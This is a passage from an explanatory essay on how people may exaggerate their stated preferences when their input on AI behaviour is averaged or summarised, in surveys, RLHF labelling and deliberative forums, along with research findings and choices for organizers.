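Rankings fall somewhere in between. Hitzig and colleagues averaged the positions participants gave each response in order to compare their scores with the crowd's preferences. Someone whose honest order is A, B, C, D could put B last if they thought it was A's main rival. This moves B down two places and leaves A first. With 17 people ranking, B's average position worsens by about 0.12 places.

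Written answers have no scale to exaggerate on, so the result depends on how someone interprets them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyzes instructions, averaging 40 words, that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for an imaginary AI model. Forceful language could influence a reader judging how strongly people feel, but it wouldn't affect a count of how many people mention each topic.

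### Pretending to dislike what others want

Software that infers people's values from their choices usually estimates several at once, such as how much they care about accuracy and about politeness. This gives people another way to gain from misreporting.

In the Moral Machine project, millions of people chose between two outcomes of an unavoidable crash involving a self-driving car. Noothigattu and colleagues (2018) proposed estimating how much weight each person gives to each feature of an outcome, then averaging those weights across people. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines how this averaging would affect a minority.

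Suppose 70% of people care only about saving as many lives as possible and 30% care only about protecting pedestrians. If everyone reports their preferences honestly, averaging gives lives a weight of 0.7 and pedestrians a weight of 0.3. Under the paper's assumptions about how outcomes vary, the car then sides with the minority in only 26% of the cases where the two groups disagree, which is less than the minority's 30% share of the population. This shortfall grows as the groups become more opposed. Drawn as arrows, the two groups' weights are 90 degrees apart in this example. If they were 150 degrees apart, the car would side with the minority in only 13% of disputed cases.

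Strategic voting makes this much worse. In the model, every group's arrow has the same length, so a group can't gain influence by claiming to care more about everything, but it can change the arrow's direction. The majority can report weights of 0.90 for lives and −0.43 for pedestrians, which would mean it wanted the car to hit pedestrians. The average is then 0.63 for lives and zero for pedestrians, and the minority loses every disputed case.

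Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority gets everything it wants in any equilibrium where neither it nor the minority chooses its report at random. If the two groups are close in size and almost directly opposed, no such equilibrium exists, and one group always has a reason to change its report. By contrast, when answers on a single scale from 0 to 10 are averaged, a minority of 30% can always keep the mean at 3 or above by reporting 10.

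For simplicity, the model assumes that everyone within a group has the same preferences and that people report their weights directly. In the real Moral Machine, members of the majority would have had to choose against pedestrians in many dilemmas, with very little individual influence and no clear idea of what others were choosing. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members don't have to coordinate if they know the group sizes and the direction of the average, but few survey participants would know either.

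They also consider two other rules. Taking the median of each weight separately removes the incentive to lie, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Picking one person at random and using that person's weights also removes the incentive to lie, and it gives the minority its fair share on average. However, the ethics of every self-driving car then depend on who is picked.

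In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) examined two methods for training language models that were designed for labelers who disagree. They proved that labelers can manipulate both.

In one of their examples, there are two labelers, the first of whom cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while response B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both labelers are honest, A gives them an average satisfaction of 0.5 and B gives them 0.375, so the model learns to give A. If the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, A's apparent average falls to 0.25, below B's 0.375. The model then learns to give B, and the first labeler's satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

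A single labeler can do far more damage in the worst case. Suppose one labeler disagrees strongly with all the others, and the responses this labeler likes happen to contain bullet points, which nobody cares about. The labeler can claim to love bullet points, and nothing in the others' answers offsets the claim because they have no opinion on the matter. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, for one of the two methods, a lie like this can leave the labelers with almost none of the satisfaction that the best model would have given them. They constructed the case to show what is possible, so it isn't an estimate of the damage a dishonest labeler would do to a typical model.

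### A remedy and what it costs

Ruling out manipulation completely can greatly reduce labelers' total satisfaction. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that a training method that never rewards lying will, in some cases, achieve at most 1/k of the best possible total satisfaction, where k is the number of labelers. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting to show that such a method must in effect either obey one fixed labeler or always choose between the same two responses, and both can be terrible for everyone else.

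They therefore propose a method that almost removes the incentive to lie, under some extra assumptions:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights from their choices, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median weight for each feature across all labelers.
3. Judge every possible way for the model to behave by the worst result that the margins of error allow.
4. Choose the behavior whose worst result is best.

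Using the median limits what a labeler can gain by claiming an extreme weight. A small incentive to lie remains because the estimates are imperfect, but it shrinks as labelers make more comparisons. Quadrupling the comparisons per labeler halves the limit on what anyone can gain.

The method assumes that the model can adjust each feature of its responses independently. This often isn't true. For example, a response that covers every objection can't also be very short. The method also assumes that a response's value to a labeler is a weighted sum of features that the developer already knows.

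The second drawback is that the method needs a lot of data. Its guarantee allows for an error that grows in proportion to the number of labelers and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each one makes. With ten times as many labelers, each would have to make 100 times as many comparisons to keep that error the same. This would be a serious problem for a public survey, where thousands of people might each answer 20 questions.

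The guarantee also relies on the median weight approaching the average weight as more labelers join, which doesn't happen when opinion is lopsided. In the example with 300 and 700 people, the median answer is 4 and the average honest answer is 4.9, and the gap would stay the same if both groups were a thousand times larger.

This theory is about labelers who care how the finished model behaves. Someone paid by the hour to compare responses may care more about finishing quickly. The risk of exaggeration is probably greater when a developer invites volunteers or interest groups, since people with strong views on the outcome are more likely to accept.

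### When participants see a summary of everyone's views

Besides changing the result directly, exaggeration might also work by changing other people's minds. In an online discussion with thousands of participants, nobody can read everything, so organizers show a summary or a few representative opinions. In *How Aggregation Functions in Mass-Deliberation Systems Can Incentivize Extremes*, Behrens, Kistner and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that some ways of choosing those opinions reward people for making extreme proposals.

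In one example, 27 people propose room temperatures. Nine want 11 to 19 °C, nine want 21 to 29 °C and nine want 31 to 39 °C, with one person at each whole degree. A computer picks three temperatures to represent them, chosen to minimize the sum of the squared distances between each proposal and the nearest representative. K-means clustering approximates this calculation. The representatives are 15, 25 and 35 °C.

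Now suppose the person who wants 32 °C asks for 55 °C instead. Because the distances are squared, one very large distance adds more to the total than many small ones, so the computer assigns one representative to this person alone and groups everyone else under the other two. The representatives become 17.9, 32.8 and 55. In the summary, 32.8 °C now looks like the middle of the debate. If people tend to move toward what looks like the middle, the exaggeration draws them toward the 32 °C this person wanted.

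The trick is fragile. If the same person asks for 54 °C, the representatives are 15, 25.6 and 38.3 °C, which helps them much less. A 50 °C limit on requests would have prevented the trick. The trick is also harder in a larger group. If ten people held each of the 27 preferences, one person would have to ask for about 92 °C to get a representative of their own, though ten people could still get one by agreeing to ask for 55 °C.

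Polis also uses k-means, but it groups people by their votes, which can only be "agree", "disagree" or "pass". No one can therefore place themselves as far from everyone else as the person who asks for 55 °C. A statement also needs support in every group to score well, so in the 2023 process, an extreme statement that pleased one group and repelled the other would have had little chance of entering the constitution.

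Coordinated groups are a more plausible concern. Suppose 50 people vote "disagree" on nearly everything and the software puts them in a third group of their own. If 90% of each of the other two groups support a statement but only 10% of the new group do, it would score 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.08, instead of about 0.81 without the third group. The 50 people would have gained a veto by appearing more hostile than they are. But they would also have lowered the scores of statements they secretly liked, and they couldn't be sure the software would group them separately.

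Polis can also draw attention to division. Huang and colleagues published the statements that best distinguished the two groups. If participants see such a list while they are still voting, those who want attention have a reason to propose something divisive. They lose that reason if organizers publish the list only after voting ends.

Behrens and colleagues think the same problem could arise when a human moderator or a language model writes the summary. A summary meant to cover the full range of opinion may give one sentence each to a view that one person holds and a view that hundreds share. They suggest showing how many people support each view, which in their example would give 17.9 °C (14 people), 32.8 °C (12 people) and 55 °C (one person). They also suggest using plain distances instead of squared ones, which in their example still gives 15, 25 and 36 after the exaggeration.

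Their example uses no real participants, and they say that the effect of such summaries on readers is still an open question. An experiment could test the idea by showing some participants a k-means summary and others a summary based on plain distances, then measuring whether the first group learns to make more extreme proposals.

### Would telling people the rule change their answers?

None of these exercises tested whether people state more extreme preferences when they know their input will be averaged. Anthropic and OpenAI did not compare people who knew how their answers would be combined with people who didn't, and the papers on strategic labelers contain mathematical proofs rather than experiments with people. The evidence therefore has to come from other kinds of decisions.

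The closest match to AI surveys is probably the campus vote in Karlsruhe, where using the mean rather than the median made no detectable difference to how extreme the votes were. If AI surveys work the same way, telling people that their answers will be averaged would make at most a minority of them exaggerate.

People probably exaggerate even less in an AI survey. A student in a group of 17 could move several euros, while a participant in a survey of 1,000 can barely move an average. Many participants also can't tell which way to exaggerate, because they have no idea what others will say about, for example, how a chatbot should discuss polygyny in rural Senegal, a subject in OpenAI's survey.

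Other differences, however, could make extreme answers more likely. Questions about political bias, free speech and racism can be partisan, unlike the bicycle workshop and the garden, so they may attract more expressive answers however the answers are combined. Advocacy groups could also tell their supporters how to answer. When only 17 people rate the responses to a prompt, each has about as much influence as a student in Karlsruhe could have had.

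An AI company could settle much of this with an inexpensive experiment. It could tell a random third of participants that it will use the mean, tell another third that it will use the median, and tell the rest nothing about the rule. With 500 people in each group, a standard test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 30% in the variance of the answers, if the answers follow a bell curve. The campus vote was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably. The company would also have to use the rules it announced, or later participants would have no reason to believe it.

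### Choices for organizers

A yes-or-no vote on a statement or a choice between two responses leaves less room for exaggeration than a rating from −10 to 10, and is enough for many questions about AI behavior. When organizers need to know how strongly people feel, giving participants a limited number of votes at least makes them set priorities.

The question should also make clear whose interests people should consider. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), researchers showed 51 people two AI constitutions and asked which they preferred personally, and then which they preferred for governing AI for the whole US population. Asking both questions helps separate exaggeration from a real difference between what someone wants for themselves and what they think is fair. Without that distinction, someone who likes blunt answers but thinks a public chatbot should be gentle could honestly give either answer.

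For a single number, the median is the safest rule if organizers accept that it ignores how far a minority is from the majority. They could also publish the mean, but a gap between the two isn't evidence of exaggeration, because in the example with 300 and 700 people the mean of the honest answers is already 0.9 points above the median. For a list of statements, a score that requires support from every group makes it harder for one faction to push through its favorites but easier for a faction to block statements.

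Criteria that participants write themselves need separate treatment. Organizers could ask a random sample of other participants to rate each one before it counts, which would dilute an exaggerated rating. Each participant would then have to rate more criteria, which would take more time.

Deciding whether to disclose the rule is harder. If people have little to gain by exaggerating, organizers lose nothing by explaining the rule, and doing so may discourage exaggeration. If the rule is the mean, explaining it shows people how to manipulate the result. Secrecy isn't a lasting solution, though. OpenAI has published both its data and its scoring formula, and 685 people from its first survey came back for the second study. Anyone who returns for a third could look up how their ratings will count. A company that says it wants public input to make its decisions more legitimate will also find it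 awkward to hide how that input counts. It seems better to choose a rule that works even when participants know it.

Organizers who average answers should keep running results hidden until voting closes, because students in the laboratory learned to exaggerate by watching the average change. In a discussion, where participants need to know what others think, organizers can show summaries with the number of supporters next to each view.

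Organizers can also look for exaggeration in the answers they already have. OpenAI's participants both rated criteria and ranked responses to the same prompts. If someone gives "stay neutral" a 10 but ranks a one-sided response first, the rating probably overstates how much they care about neutrality. But they may have misunderstood the criterion or liked the response for another reason, so a single mismatch proves little. Exaggeration would be a likely explanation if mismatches were much more common for criteria rated 10 than for those rated 6, or among people who knew that OpenAI would average their ratings.

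## Group discussion and citizens' assemblies

An average always lies between the lowest and highest answers that went into it. A group that talks before it decides can end up outside the range of its members' initial answers, because they can change their minds. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members in total, and compared each jury's award with what its members had favored before they talked.

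Galton wanted juries to take the middle figure instead of the average, but the juries in *Deliberating About Dollars* systematically awarded more than the middle figure. The researchers think that arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. When jurors rated how severe the punishment should be instead of naming a sum, discussion made high ratings higher and low ratings lower, which can happen without anyone exaggerating.

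### Changed minds and changed statements

Suppose a resident privately wants a library budget of 80 but says during a meeting that 60 would do. An argument about costs may have persuaded them, or they may have noticed that everyone else wanted less. They may have accepted 60 in return for longer opening hours, or they may want to look reasonable in front of people they will spend the weekend with.

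A persuasive argument changes the outcome a resident most prefers, while a deal or politeness changes only what they say they prefer. Asking residents for a private answer after the meeting can help show whether their preferences changed.

| Why the resident said 60 | Likely private answer afterward |
|---|---|
| A new argument persuaded them | 60 |
| Most other people wanted less | 60 if this made them doubt their own view, 80 if they only wanted to fit in |
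| They made a deal | 80 |
| They wanted to look reasonable | 80 |

The organizer also needs each participant's private answer from before the meeting, and ideally a control group that fills in both questionnaires without meeting. The control group shows how much opinions would have changed without the meeting.

Answering a final questionnaire in private removes the audience, but residents still have an incentive to exaggerate if the organizer averages the answers. A resident who now wants 60 may still write 30 to offset the others. People who have argued for 60 all afternoon may also write 60 to stay consistent. A shift in private answers is therefore better evidence of a real change of opinion when the questionnaire has little effect on the decision.

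### Like-minded groups

*Group polarization* is the tendency of people who lean the same way to lean further after talking to each other. The classic example is an experiment that Moscovici and Zavalloni published in 1969. According to Brauer (1995), French students who already liked Charles de Gaulle and disliked Americans held both attitudes more strongly after discussion.

A group's average can become more extreme even if nobody moves beyond the majority's original position. If four people want 70 and one wants 20, the average is 60. If the fifth person then moves to 70, the average rises to 70. Individual positions can also become more extreme, and one likely reason is that most of the arguments people hear in such a group favor the side they already prefer.

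In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) studied 63 people from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Small groups, each from a single city, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Members recorded their views anonymously before and after the discussion, and each group tried to agree on an answer. On all three issues, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative.

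Strategic exaggeration is an unlikely explanation, since the answers were anonymous and decided nothing. But the study had only 63 participants in a handful of groups, and each group consisted of like-minded people from one city. It therefore doesn't show how the same people would have responded to discussion in mixed groups.

### Mixed groups with balanced briefings

Deliberative Polling, a method associated with the political scientist James Fishkin, is meant to expose people to the mix of views that the Colorado groups lacked. Organizers recruit a random sample of the public and give them briefing materials with arguments on both sides. Participants talk in small moderated groups and question experts who disagree. They fill in the same confidential questionnaire before and after, and don't have to reach a group decision.

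*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on America in One Room, the best-known American example. In September 2019, 526 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing 47 policy proposals in groups of about 13. They rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). A control group of 844 voters answered the same questions without taking part.

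On 26 of the proposals, Democrats and Republicans started far apart, with at least 15% of each party at opposite ends of the scale. After the weekend, the gap between the parties' average ratings had narrowed on 22 of them. Fishkin and colleagues count 19 of the changes as significant, including one where the gap hardly changed but both parties ended up on the same side. The table shows four of the 26.

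| Proposal | Democrats' average | Republicans' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Tax capital gains like wages | 6.35 → 6.49 | 4.61 → 4.58 | 1.74 → 1.91 |

The gap between the parties sometimes narrowed even though one of them became more extreme. On refugees, Democrats moved closer to their end of the scale, but Republicans moved even more in the same direction. Republicans became more opposed to the minimum wage increase and the bond, but Democrats' support for both fell by more.

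Among partisans who had started at 0 or 10, the two sides moved closer on all 26 proposals. Some of this movement could occur without anyone changing their mind, because people at the ends of the scale can move only inward. Someone who answers a little carelessly might write 10 the first time and 8 the second. The control group could drift inward in the same way, but the narrowing remained significant on all 26 proposals after the researchers allowed for the control group's changes.

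The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that had started out less polarized. This kind of discussion seems to narrow the widest gaps without producing agreement on everything.

### Why the two kinds of group differ

The Dallas weekend differed from the Colorado discussions in almost every respect. Participants met people from the other party, read arguments for both sides and questioned experts. Moderators made sure the groups covered the opposing arguments. Nobody took a show of hands, and the groups did not have to agree. Fishkin and colleagues think many partisans had never seriously considered the other side's arguments, and that the weekend made them do so. That would explain the results, but the experiment tested all these features together, so it can't show which ones mattered.

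Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier Deliberative Polls in which people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, reports an experiment inside a Deliberative Poll about airport expansion and revenue-sharing among towns around New Haven, Connecticut. Half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed revenue-sharing first, which let the researchers separate the effect of the discussions from everything else. The discussions had a much larger effect for revenue-sharing than for the airport, which was already a prominent local controversy.

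The same study examined whether discussion brings people's rankings of the options closer to being single-peaked. If people come to see an issue as a choice along one scale, the median becomes a safer way to combine their answers.

Moderating a discussion may matter more than mixing people with different views. In a Finnish experiment published in 2015, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä gave like-minded groups a facilitator and rules for a fair discussion about immigration. The groups that opposed immigration did not become more hostile to it and, if anything, became less so.

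### Who comes, and how long it lasts

People who give up a weekend to discuss policy may be unusually open to persuasion. In Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots, which used the same method in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, most of the people approached did not take part. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people from its volunteer panels, according to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024). About a third were interested in taking part, and 39% of those invited did. At that rate, if everyone interested had been invited, about one in eight of the people interviewed would have come.

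YouGov weighted the results to match each country's population on characteristics such as age, gender and education, but weighting can't correct for differences in open-mindedness or liking for debate. The control group only partly solves this problem. Its members had also expressed interest, but 74% of them completed the final survey, compared with the 39% who turned up for the discussions. People willing to fill in a second questionnaire may differ from those willing to spend a weekend talking to strangers.

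The effects on policy opinions also fade. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined the answers to the 26 polarized questions into scores from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the Dallas participants moved from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend and were back up to 4.01 ten months later. On the economy, they moved from 4.26 to 4.79, then back to 4.34. Compared with the control group, little of the change in policy views remained, but differences in voting were still present a year later.

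Fading doesn't prove that the participants were insincere in Dallas. They went home to their usual friends and news sources in an election year, and they may have forgotten the arguments that persuaded them. Fishkin and colleagues argue that a public consultation needs people's opinions while the arguments are fresh, so a later reversal doesn't undermine it. This is reasonable for a decision the organizer makes soon afterward, but less convincing for rules meant to reflect the public's values for years.

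### Changing position before anyone has spoken

People sometimes change their stated opinions before they hear any arguments. In experiments that Cialdini and colleagues published in 1973 as *Attitudinal Politics*, students who learned that they would soon discuss an issue with another person moved their answers toward the middle of the scale before the discussion. They moved back when the experimenters called it off.

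This is good evidence that the students changed what they said rather than what they believed, because they had learned nothing new about the issue. A moderate position is easier to defend and makes its holder look open-minded. The students also returned to their old positions immediately, so this *anticipatory moderation* differs from the shifts after America in One Room, which faded slowly.

When two people bargain and expect to split the difference between their opening positions, they are in effect averaging them, so each has a reason to exaggerate. In a discussion, however, they have to defend an exaggerated position and lose credibility if their reasons are poor, whereas they don't have to give reasons when their input is only averaged.

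In a 1976 follow-up study, Cialdini and colleagues found that students who expected to discuss an issue that affected them personally became more extreme beforehand, while those with less at stake became more moderate. This fits the idea that people harden their positions when the outcome matters to them. But the students expected a discussion, with nothing to divide between them, so preparing their arguments may have strengthened their views.

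Studies of negotiation offer better evidence that an ambitious opening helps. In *First Offers as Anchors* (2001), Galinsky and Mussweiler found that whichever side made the first offer in a price negotiation tended to get the better deal. But the participants were assigned roles as buyers and sellers, so the finding has the same limit as the laboratory experiments with assigned preferences.

Anticipatory shifts can also distort the first measurement in a before-and-after comparison. If people moderate their first answers because they know a discussion is coming, and then answer honestly at the end, the discussion will seem to have made them more extreme. If they make their first answers more extreme instead, the discussion will seem to have moderated them. Organizers can reduce the problem by asking for opinions before they mention any discussion.

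### Forums on AI that average ratings

Meta's forums with the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab base their results on participants' ratings. In the 2023 forum, 1,545 participants discussed 38 proposals by video and rated them privately before and after the event. The proposals covered questions such as whether chatbots should tell people they are not human and whether users should be able to have romantic relationships with them. The video platform managed the speaking queue, prompted people who had not spoken and intervened if someone was uncivil.

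In November 2025, another 319 Americans discussed AI glasses in the same way. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published the average rating of each proposal and the share of participants who supported it, opposed it or had no opinion.

| Proposal | Average rating | Support | Oppose | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses always watch and decide for themselves what to record | 3.1 → 2.4 | 18% → 16% | 55% → 73% | 13% → 4% |
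| The glasses decide what to record but ask first | 5.6 → 5.6 | 41% → 46% | 29% → 33% | 15% → 4% |
| The glasses record only when the user tells them to | 7.9 → 8.6 | 73% → 86% | 9% → 3% | 10% → 2% |

On the first and last of these proposals, participants leaned one way before the discussion and further that way after it. Average ratings changed significantly on nine of the first 22 proposals in the results, and eight of the nine moved further from the middle of the scale.

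That looks like group polarization, even though the forum had balanced briefings and a sample chosen to represent the country. Random assignment doesn't produce balanced groups when most of the public agrees. A random group of ten would have had about seven people who wanted full control over recording and one who did not, so most of the talk may well have come from one side. Another explanation is that people learned about the risks to privacy and formed firmer views, and the averages can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

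Part of the change also comes from people who had no opinion at first and so count only toward the second average. On the proposal that the glasses should ask first, support and opposition both grew while the average stayed the same. A fairer comparison would use only participants who gave a rating both times.

A participant who prefers 7 can exaggerate by writing 10 on the final questionnaire, but with 319 participants this raises the average by less than a hundredth of a point and leaves the share in support unchanged. Exaggeration could have more effect in the small groups, where one forceful speaker might influence the ratings of a dozen people.

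The later forum on AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, involved Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people in the United States and India took part in November 2025. They were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks and wary of medical and financial ones, but became more open to those if the agent needed the user's approval before finalizing anything. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), they also preferred agents that ask users about cultural norms to agents that infer the norms from users' location or language.

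This forum also surveyed people before and after they deliberated. The companies then decide what to do with the findings. Meta says the purpose is to understand what people expect from the technology. As in OpenAI's survey, participants could not know how their answers would affect the decision. A conditional answer such as "yes, if I approve it first" is also hard to exaggerate on a scale from 0 to 10.

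Participants may see more reason to exaggerate when the subject is a particular law. In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a Deliberative Poll on the proposals in Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions about consumers. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado. Even in the group of 52, one person who answers 10 instead of 7 moves the average by only about 0.06 points.

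### Software that drafts a group's statement

Some groups want a text that everyone can accept instead of a set of averages. In 2024, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system for writing one, the Habermas Machine, in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*. They tested it on British political questions rather than on rules for AI.

The process has several steps:

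1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner.
4. Members criticize the winning statement in writing.
5. The system drafts revised statements, and the members say which they prefer.

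The study's 5,734 participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views were often closer together afterward. The successful statements took account of dissenting opinions while respecting the majority's position.

Participants could exaggerate in their written opinions and criticisms, even though no numbers are averaged here and they can't simply ask for 100 to get 60. Suppose four members want to lower the voting age to 16 and the fifth is mildly against it. If the fifth writes that they could never accept the change, the models may predict that this member will rank any strongly worded draft last, which gives a draft with more concessions a better chance of winning. This incentive to exaggerate is stronger when a system tries harder to include dissenters.

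Exaggerating could backfire, because the statement also has to appeal to the other four members, and under a voting rule they may outvote a member who won't compromise. The study measured how much people liked the statements and whether their views converged. To measure exaggeration, researchers could repeat the study with assigned preferences.

### Assemblies that vote, and consultations open to everyone

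A citizens' assembly usually ends with a vote on recommendations its members helped write. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations "with strong consensus".

Since members vote yes or no on the finished text, they are more likely to exaggerate earlier, while they are still arguing about the wording. Suppose an assembly of 40 requires 75% support. Any 11 members can then block a recommendation. Members who would reluctantly accept a ban on facial recognition could say that they will vote against it unless the assembly adds exceptions. If the others believe them and add the exceptions, these members get a text closer to what they want and can sincerely vote yes.

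A higher threshold makes such threats more powerful because fewer people are needed to carry them out. At 90%, five members are enough. But a lower threshold lets the majority ignore a minority that sincerely objects. Three weekends together may discourage bluffing, since members get to know each other and have to keep explaining themselves.

Factions in an assembly could also trade votes, with one supporting another's recommendation on data centers in return for support for its own on policing. Some yes votes would then be insincere, even though no single answer would look extreme. Vote trading would be hard to detect from the totals, but if members privately rated each recommendation before the vote, the ratings would show who had voted for recommendations they disliked.

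California opened its consultation on AI to every resident. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the strongest support: making AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely. One participant wanted to force companies to "open up their black box".

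People gain little by exaggerating when organizers summarize comments by theme. But an open consultation attracts people with strong views, so the result can look more extreme than public opinion even if every comment is sincere. Selecting participants at random protects against this better, although the recruitment figures for Meta's forum show that the protection is far from complete.

Some people want assemblies to have much more power over AI. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of governments and AI companies. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to become part of international AI governance. If an assembly could slow AI development, its members and everyone trying to influence them would have far more reason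 to exaggerate than participants in any forum so far.

### Choices for organizers of discussions

Mixed tables are a sensible default when the public is divided, but random seating won't guarantee that people at every table hear the minority's case. If 10% of people hold a view, about a third of tables of ten will include none of them. The briefing materials and the moderator then have to supply the missing arguments. Organizers could instead use the first questionnaire to place one or two dissenters at each table, although a lone dissenter may keep quiet. The Finnish result suggests that good moderation can help even where mixing isn't possible.

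Secret final ballots protect people from pressure to agree with their table, but they also let people exaggerate without embarrassment. Unlike a freeski judge, whose scores are public, someone can argue for 60 all weekend and then secretly write 100. Secrecy therefore works best when the final question gives little reward for exaggeration, as with a yes-or-no vote or numbers that the organizer combines by taking the median.

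Recording participants' private views before the discussion takes little effort and makes it possible to tell whether people were persuaded or agreed only to be polite. Organizers should keep these answers hidden from the other participants. People may feel bound to defend answers that others have seen, and those who expect their answers to be shown may use them as bargaining positions.

Researchers could also use online forums to measure whether people exaggerate when they start talking. The Stanford lab has transcripts of the discussions and private ratings from before and after. A panel of readers who haven't seen the ratings could place each participant's first statement on the same scale from 0 to 10. If the statements are more moderate than the private ratings, participants are probably trying to look reasonable. If they are more extreme, participants may be bargaining or expressing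 themselves. To tell these apart, the organizer could tell some groups that they must agree on a number at the end and others that they only have to talk. Bargainers should start with more extreme positions when the group has to agree, while people who mainly want to express themselves should start with about the same position either way.
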